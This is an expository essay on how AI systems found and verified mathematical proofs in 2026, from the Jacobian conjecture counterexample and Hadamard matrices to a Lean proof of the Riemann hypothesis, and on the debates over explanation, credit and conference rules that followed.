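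Search became an ordinary tool mainly in number theory, combinatorics, graph theory and finite group theory, where small cases are easy to list. Colton, for example, studied graphs whose points are the divisors of a number, with two points joined if one divides the other. He wanted to know which numbers give a planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn without crossing lines. He used the program Maple to test every number from 1 to 100 and found that the graph for 30 is not planar. The graph for any number with three different prime factors contains the same pattern, so it is not planar either. A few more observations of this kind showed that the graph is planar only for 1 and for numbers of the form p, p², p³, pq or p²q, where p and q are different primes.

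Colton worked out the theorem and its proof together, by looking at cases. He says this is common, although publications usually keep the two separate. The finished proof covers all numbers without the computer run from 1 to 100, so a paper could leave the run out. Counting the papers that mention a computer could therefore miss such searches.

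## How machine-found proofs differ from exhaustive search

In most of the searches described so far, people supplied the argument and a computer went through the cases. In a machine-found proof, an AI system produces the argument as well. The best-known examples of 2026 range in length from three short polynomials to 17 million lines of Lean.

### A loop of proposing and checking

Most of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model can write a proof this way, but the procedure does not guarantee that the proof is correct.

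Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes several systems that he and his colleagues work on. One of them, Rethlas, checks proofs in a separate step. One copy of a model writes a proof as a series of lemmas. A second copy checks it for errors and gaps, and receives only the finished text and its references, not the reasoning that led to them. The first copy then uses the second copy's report to try again, and this repeats until a report lists no critical errors and no gaps.

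In August 2026, after Claude found a new result about the zeta function, copies of the model reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for an earlier version of the result and proved it again from scratch, according to Anthropic. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work.

Language models are unreliable referees. They miss many errors and report some that don't exist, according to *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

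A proof assistant is much stricter, but someone first has to write the argument in its language. In May a Google researcher told Castelvecchi that this was feasible for "only a handful of problems". Three months later Claude wrote out a complete proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean in about eleven days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* recounts. (That was not a machine-found proof, because mathematicians already knew how to prove the theorem.)

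### Searching among arguments

The loop searches through possible arguments rather than through the cases of a problem. Older programs also searched this way, using fixed rules. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a question about systems of logic that had been open since the 1930s. EQP could search systematically because every step in the proof is an equation derived from other equations.

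Nobody could list all the arguments that a mathematician might write in ordinary language. The number of possible texts a thousand tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has about 4,700 digits. A language model narrows the search by giving high probabilities to continuations that resemble the mathematics it was trained on. The software around the model narrows it further. Rethlas, for example, has instructions for trying small examples and splitting a problem into parts, a search engine for published theorems, and a record of failed approaches.

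Machine-found proofs still involve a great deal of searching. Liu describes a run of a larger system, Danus, on a problem about matroids, which are abstract structures studied in combinatorics. Seven copies of a model worked for about five days and proved 3,157 intermediate facts, but the final proof needed only 499 of them. On a problem in geometry, a newer system, Pharos, proved 273 harder facts and used only four.

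This process is not exhaustive. The model may repeat one idea and never try another, and it doesn't track which arguments remain, so its failure to find a proof doesn't show that there isn't one. Rethlas failed in all three of its attempts at the matroid problem, although the mathematician Ronnie Cheng had already solved it. Lam's program, by contrast, covered every case, so its failure to find a projective plane of order 10 showed that none exists.

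### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can be undone by the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be undone nearby. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be undone everywhere by a single polynomial map.

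On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that cannot. He had found it with the model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends three different points to the same image, so it has no inverse.

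| Point (x, y, z) | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

People also checked the map in Lean within a day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check in Isabelle. The conjecture is also false in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended with extra variables that it leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case, which Liu says experts care about most, is still open.

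The formulas do not show why the map works. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, quotes Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, as saying that one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians had an explanation within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of similar maps on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July.

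Terence Tao gave another explanation on his blog, What's new. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics come from three different pairs of factors. For instance, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = (t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2). Once the scale is fixed, the multiplication can still be undone locally if the two factors have no root in common, because after a small change to the cubic, one can still tell which root came from the linear factor.

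Alpöge's map is this multiplication restricted to a three-dimensional set of pairs. Polynomial changes of variable turn that set into ordinary three-dimensional space, but Tao had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for this.

### Was it brute force?

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not surprised by the counterexample. The essay *Brute intelligence* quotes him as saying that AI will find a concise counterexample that people have missed because "it's a pain to search through all this stuff". On this view, the model succeeded because it could do a search that people find tedious, as Lander and Parkin's CDC 6600 did.

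In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) judges the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish. Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables. The map consists of three polynomials, so 360 would be a fairer count, but that is still far below 1,329, and someone choosing coefficients blindly would have almost no chance of finding the map.

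The search space is far smaller for anyone who knows what form the answer should take. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) derives Alpöge's map by hand, up to a rescaling of its variables and outputs. Van den Essen fixes the third polynomial as x + x²y + x³z, assumes that the other two contain z only to the first power, and then makes the simplest choice at each step. This leaves only three unknown numbers, which a few equations determine.

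Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 but found this route only after seeing the answer, which suggested the third polynomial. So the hard part was choosing the family of maps, and the arithmetic afterwards was easy. Tao's count rules out a blind search of all maps of degree seven, but not what Blumberg had in mind, since the model may have tried many promising families and tested each one.

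Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* takes the middle view that the AI seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. That is plausible, but a guess. Van den Essen wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example.

### Hadamard matrices up to order 2,000

The same uncertainty surrounds a result from the following month. Since 2005, 668 had been the smallest size for which no Hadamard matrix was known. On 12 August, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, working with Claude, announced matrices of size 668 and of the eleven other missing sizes below 2,000. They published the matrices as a single string of signs, with a short program to assemble them, but did not explain how they had found the matrices.

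A computer can check a matrix of size 668 almost at once by confirming that each of its 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 places. In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified all twelve matrices and worked out their structure. The matrix of size 668 is built mainly from four blocks of side 166, arranged in a standard pattern with a border four entries wide. In each block, every row is the row above shifted by one place, so the blocks' first rows determine everything inside the border.

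This structure reduces the number of unknown signs from 446,224 to 664. That still leaves about 10²⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The 1961 search for a matrix of size 92 involved 18 trillion.

Some of the other matrices show signs of how the search was narrowed. At size 1,948, the signs within each block repeat in a regular way, so only 220 can be chosen freely. In a valid set of four blocks, the strengths of four waves, one from each block, must add up to the same total at every frequency. At five of the sizes, including 1,948, each block supplies close to a quarter of that total at every frequency. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most one in 2⁵⁷ comparable solutions would be this even, which suggests that the search considered only such sequences. They found no sign of either restriction at size 668.

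Geordie Williamson, Oded Yacobi and Paul Zinn-Justin used a learned model for the same problem, and their method is public. Their program makes small changes to a candidate to improve it, and a neural network trained on the program's earlier output guides the search. The program has found matrices of sizes up to 252.

The conjecture that such matrices exist for every size that is a multiple of 4 remains open. Egan and colleagues found matrices of sixteen more sizes, and the smallest size with no known matrix is now 2,396.

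### Points at distance one

Some conjectures cannot be refuted by any single object. One concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 100 × 100 grid with unit spacing has 10,000 points and 19,800 such pairs, about two per point. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs never grows much faster than n. More precisely, for any fixed ε > 0, it stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

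No single arrangement of points can refute the conjecture, because it allows exceptions for n below some unspecified threshold. A refutation requires infinitely many arrangements, with more and more points, whose counts stay above n¹⁺ᵋ for some fixed ε.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found such a construction. It uses number fields, which are number systems of the kind Kummer studied, and an argument named after Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote an explanation. According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal such as the *Annals* because the method is new. Days later Anthropic reported that another model, Claude Mythos, had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

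A machine found this proof, but it has little in common with the output of a SAT solver. It has no long list of cases, and specialists can read it as they would a colleague's paper and try its method on other problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November, Alpöge published a short explanatory note and the 17 million lines of Lean in which he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A day later, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

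A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks. The new version is less than half a percent as long as the first, so most of the original length was evidently unnecessary. It is not much longer than Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. By contrast, the certificate for Graham's question is long because it has to cover every colouring, and nobody knows how to shorten it to something a person could read.

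Mathematicians may yet learn a great deal from the Riemann proof. Williams wrote on 24 November that it was too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through possible moves. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the proof's files into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the four other formal proofs on his map, and 29% of the links between steps join two different fields. These figures are weak evidence for the comparison with Deep Blue because they describe the finished proof and not how many alternatives Claude tried.

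### Where search ends and judgement begins

Liu regards the older computer-assisted proofs as more or less brute force. The computers followed fixed rules and did only what a person could have done with enough time. From about 2016, programs used learned models to decide which example or proof step to try next. Liu calls this a form of intuition, but considers it close to brute force when people fix a narrow search space in advance and a program checks every candidate automatically. In his view, the model then prunes a search tree. He thinks the results of 2025 and 2026 are different in nature, but admits that the exact boundary is debatable.

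Liu's two criteria do not always give the same answer. A program can check the Riemann proof, but nobody had listed the possible arguments beforehand. Liu places the Hadamard matrices among the newer results, yet they may fit his description of the older ones if the search was confined to a few standard block patterns. The unit-distance proof meets neither criterion. The better test seems to be whether someone fixed the search space in advance, since a strict automatic check is useful for any kind of proof.

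Judgement is also needed after a proof is complete. Rethlas took about five hours to refute a conjecture that certain polynomials attached to matroids have only real roots. It had been given only that conjecture and stopped after refuting it. The mathematicians who studied its counterexample turned it into a general method, which they used to refute a second conjecture.

The table compares two of the machine-found proofs with the 2016 search that answered Graham's question about a² + b² = c².

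| | Graham's question, 2016 | Unit distances, 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the reduction or main argument? | People | An OpenAI model | Alpöge and Claude |
| What is the output? | A certificate of almost 200 terabytes | A written proof | 17 million lines of Lean, later 76,000 |
| Who can check it? | Anyone with a checker and about 29,000 processor-hours | Specialists | Anyone with a proof checker who understands the formal statement |
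| Can it be rerun? | Yes, with the same answer | The model might find another proof or none | The check can, but the model might find another proof or none |
| What does a reader learn? | That the limit is 7,825 | A new method | So far, mainly that the hypothesis is true |

Rerunning a language model may give a different answer because its output is partly random. This matters less than it would for a search like Lam's, where the run itself was the evidence. Once someone has checked a machine-found proof, nobody needs to trust the process that produced it. But without a public record of the run, other mathematicians cannot learn which approaches failed or how the successful one was chosen. Van den Essen and Egan's team had to work backwards from the finished objects.

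## Positions on machine-found proofs and the precedent of computer search

Several proof checkers accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, which left little reason to dispute its correctness. Mathematicians argue instead about whether a correct proof is enough when nobody can explain it, and about who deserves credit when an AI system finds a proof. Critics of the four-colour proof raised the first question in 1976, so the history of computer search offers some evidence on it.

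### Proofs that nobody can explain

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that someone who understands it can check it without taking anyone's word and pass its ideas on to others. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg took a similar view a year before the Riemann proof appeared. He said he would not call a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis a proof, and added, "I just don't care that that exists." Cutts (2026), who quotes him in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading the proof's 17 million lines would take more than 13 years of full-time work. But she points out that nobody has to read them to know the theorem is true, because a much simpler program has checked them.

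Mathematicians have accepted unreadable computations before. Nobody can read all the refutations behind R(4,5) = 25, but people worked out the reduction and could see why the computation would settle the question. In 2024, Duede and Davey defended knowledge of the four-colour theorem on similar grounds, since Appel and Haken understood what their program was doing. Alpöge had less of this understanding. McBurnett quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish line. Someone can therefore consistently accept the older proofs and still object to this one.

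A readable proof is not necessarily more reliable. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis was unreadable but correct, while Alessandro Masullo's readable 940-page proof, written entirely by a human and released at about the same time, was wrong. According to McBurnett, some ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

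### Less credit for being first

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up waiting for the other three. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and digesting results. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even when a proof assistant has verified it. This is milder than De Toffoli and Duede's position, because an incomplete proof can still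 be finished.

Tao finds that AI systems often explain trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. People's proofs usually show where the author struggled, for instance in an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Too much polishing by an AI can remove these signs.

After the computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, mathematicians did much of the work that Tao wants to encourage, but slowly. Robertson and colleagues simplified the proof in 1997, and Gonthier formalised it in 2005. Hales's team needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Mathematicians could not give hundreds of theorems that much attention, so either AI will also have to help with Tao's later stages, or mathematicians will have to choose which results deserve the effort.

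David Bessis, a mathematician turned writer, worries that checking proofs in Lean reduces what people learn from them, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). François Charton, an engineer at AxiomMath, replies that software can also translate Lean back into lemmas and ordinary language.

Formal checking did not have this effect on the earlier proofs. Gonthier's work left the 1997 paper as readable as before, and Gauthier and Brown noticed a shorter argument for R(4,5) = 25 while formalising it. But they all started from a proof they understood, whereas the Riemann proof had no readable original. Cutts reports that an AI wrote a 250,000-page draft, which Alpöge considered unfit to release. Bessis's worry therefore fits this case much better than the older ones.

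### Will acceptance follow, as it did after 1976?

*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says that mathematicians have adapted to earlier technological challenges to their standard of proof and will do so again. It also says that those challenges moved mathematics towards the natural sciences, where well-conducted experiments count alongside theory. The *Annals* did come to treat the computer part of a proof rather like an experiment, but certificates and proof assistants moved mathematics in the opposite direction, towards more complete deduction.

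Doubts about the four-colour theorem faded after 1976 mainly because the proofs and the checking improved, though Haken also pointed to the retirement of older objectors. There is little sign that the critics who wanted an explanation changed their minds, and people were still making the same complaint in 2026. With the Riemann hypothesis, the checking came first, so similar doubts hardly arose. The remaining objection is the lack of an explanation, which better checking never provided for the four-colour theorem.

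In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) also draws on the four-colour dispute, arguing that a proof can certify a conclusion without showing why it holds. He adds the philosopher Yehuda Rav's view that a proof contains methods and connections not stated in its theorem. The comparison with the four-colour proof fits the Riemann proof as Alpöge first released it, but it fits the unit-distance proof badly, because specialists could read that proof and use its method. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, people adapted it within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

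Explanations are also appearing much faster than they did for the four-colour theorem. By the end of November, Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page exposition of the Riemann proof and Jimmie Adriazola a 73-page account. AI systems did much of the writing under their direction, and Adriazola's account lists the steps he still takes on trust. By then, the company AxiomMath had extended the method to families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. A long machine-written exposition does not pass Tao's test, which is whether a person can explain the proof to experts.

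Another apparent parallel is that easily stated problems are solved first, but in computer search it mattered more whether a single example or a finite check could settle the question. The problems that computers settled between 1950 and 1976 include Euler's conjecture on sums of powers and the four-colour theorem, which anyone can understand, but Goldbach's and Collatz's conjectures are just as simple to state and are still open.

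AI systems also began with short questions, many of them posed by Erdős. In May 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. By October OpenAI was releasing results in most broad areas of mathematics, and only about a fifth of them were counterexamples. Any lead that simple questions had lasted months, whereas computer search stayed confined to finite questions for decades.

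### Comparisons with chess and with the crisis in foundations

In October, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) filed a comment by Jake Boggan under his blog tag "deep-blue", the name of the chess computer. Boggan had spent thousands of hours on a problem that OpenAI's model had apparently solved. He had enjoyed the work, and the news made him sad "in a far-off way". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with "Move 37", a famous move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

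These comparisons capture how it feels when a machine overtakes people at their life's work, but they are less helpful for understanding what happens next. Chess players can start a new game however strong computers become, but once somebody has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. However, other mathematicians can build on the proof, and mathematics has no fixed supply of problems. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, quotes the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, who rejects the idea that mathematicians simply pull conjectures "from a box" and try to prove them.

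*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a possible experiment that the number theorist Peter Sarnak based on the comparison with games. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, without studying human games. Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test" would give a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians proved decades ago, but no outside data or theory. Today's systems learned from a vast human literature, so their success does not show that they could succeed without it.

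Tao draws on an older precedent, the crisis in the foundations of mathematics between about 1900 and 1930. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the informal rules for sets, and mathematicians eventually replaced those rules with explicit axioms. Proof assistants depend on that kind of precision. Tao expects a similar benefit if mathematicians now have to state their goals and values openly. After 1976, journals did something similar on a small scale when they wrote down how they would referee computer proofs, although the *Annals* was still revising its approach in 2004.

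But a contradiction forces everyone to give something up, and people can test new axioms by checking whether they avoid it. There is no such test for values, and Tao himself says that logic alone cannot settle the question. The earlier crisis also arose within mathematics, whereas companies now largely determine how fast the new results arrive.

### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, which has no precedent in computer search. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) collects the main figures.

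| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a claimed result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases solved | a further 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78, or 21% |
| With the prompts published | 10 |

The full solutions come to about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems problems that they had solved but never published. In June, at least one of four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. This higher rate is not directly comparable with the 6%, because the First Proof problems were already known to be within reach.

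OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also repaired fourteen manuscripts, and Liu reports that a checking program he works on found mistakes in eleven of the preprints. Other results in the release also depend on one another. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results in the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

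OpenAI found the sign error within a day, while the mistakes in the 1937 argument for Fermat's last theorem lasted sixteen years. But finding one error quickly does not show how many remain. Twelve referees worked for years on a single proof, Hales's, and could not certify it. The Lean proofs reduce the checking left to referees, though by 10 October nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems.

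Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes the reaction of the group theorist Xiaolei Wu, who found almost all the major open problems of his field on OpenAI's list. Henry Wilton expected that checking and digesting the papers he cared about would take months. He called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, because they give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A single computer search, such as Lam's, used up only one problem.

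### Ownership and credit

Armies and companies owned many of the early computers too, and the Lehmers could use only spare hours. But other researchers could write their own programs, as Lehman did when he repeated Haselgrove's calculation. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the internal model that wrote the October manuscripts. Anyone can check a Lean proof with free software, so where one exists, private ownership of the model makes the result little less certain. But it prevents others from studying how the model found its results and why it failed on other problems.

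Disputes over credit began before the October release. In August OpenAI published results on ten open problems, and Liu reports that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Roman Sauer later recognised one of his techniques in two October solutions to problems in very different areas. He was "stunned" but did not complain. His case shows how much these proofs can draw on particular people's work.

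Wilton objected that the October papers named no human authors. OpenAI had explained its position in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but holds that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about. The question of authorship hardly arose for Lander and Parkin, since they had designed the search their computer carried out.

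### New rules and organisations

Many mathematicians worry more about training than about credit. Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, fears that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the subject. According to The Decoder, Timothy Gowers wrote on his blog that the literature might grow enormously with no community left that understood it.

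A working group that included Walter Dean and Rodrigo Ochigame, both of whom have written about computer proofs, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June. It grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It warns that AI could disrupt hiring and funding, and put researchers without access to the technology at a disadvantage. Its 23 recommendations include the following:

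- Mathematicians should disclose their use of AI and other automated tools.
- Credit, and responsibility for correctness, should remain with people.
- Results should continue to appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.
- Organisations might require a human description of the central arguments, and formal verification where appropriate.

The declaration is voluntary. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed it, according to The Decoder. Gowers broadly supports it but has not signed. OpenAI's authorship policy contradicts the second recommendation.

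The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September, takes a harder line. It condemned the October release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. Aaronson nevertheless wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better and to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject.

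STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted binding rules for its 2027 meeting, though its committee calls them experiments. The committee feared a flood of papers whose authors could not answer basic questions about them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Each author could submit at most five papers, by 2 November. All authors must be human and named, and they must disclose any substantial use of AI. The papers are public. Reviewers may also use AI if the authors consent.

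Each paper also needed a 20- to 30-minute video, presented by one of its authors, by 16 November. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is close to Tao's rule of thumb but differs from the *Annals*' policy on computer proofs, under which referees examine the precautions against error. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years, but nobody knows how many it would have received without the limit.

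FOCS, the other main conference in the field, discussed changes at its business meeting on 9 November. It is now running a non-binding survey on reviewing and format, open until 4 January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*).
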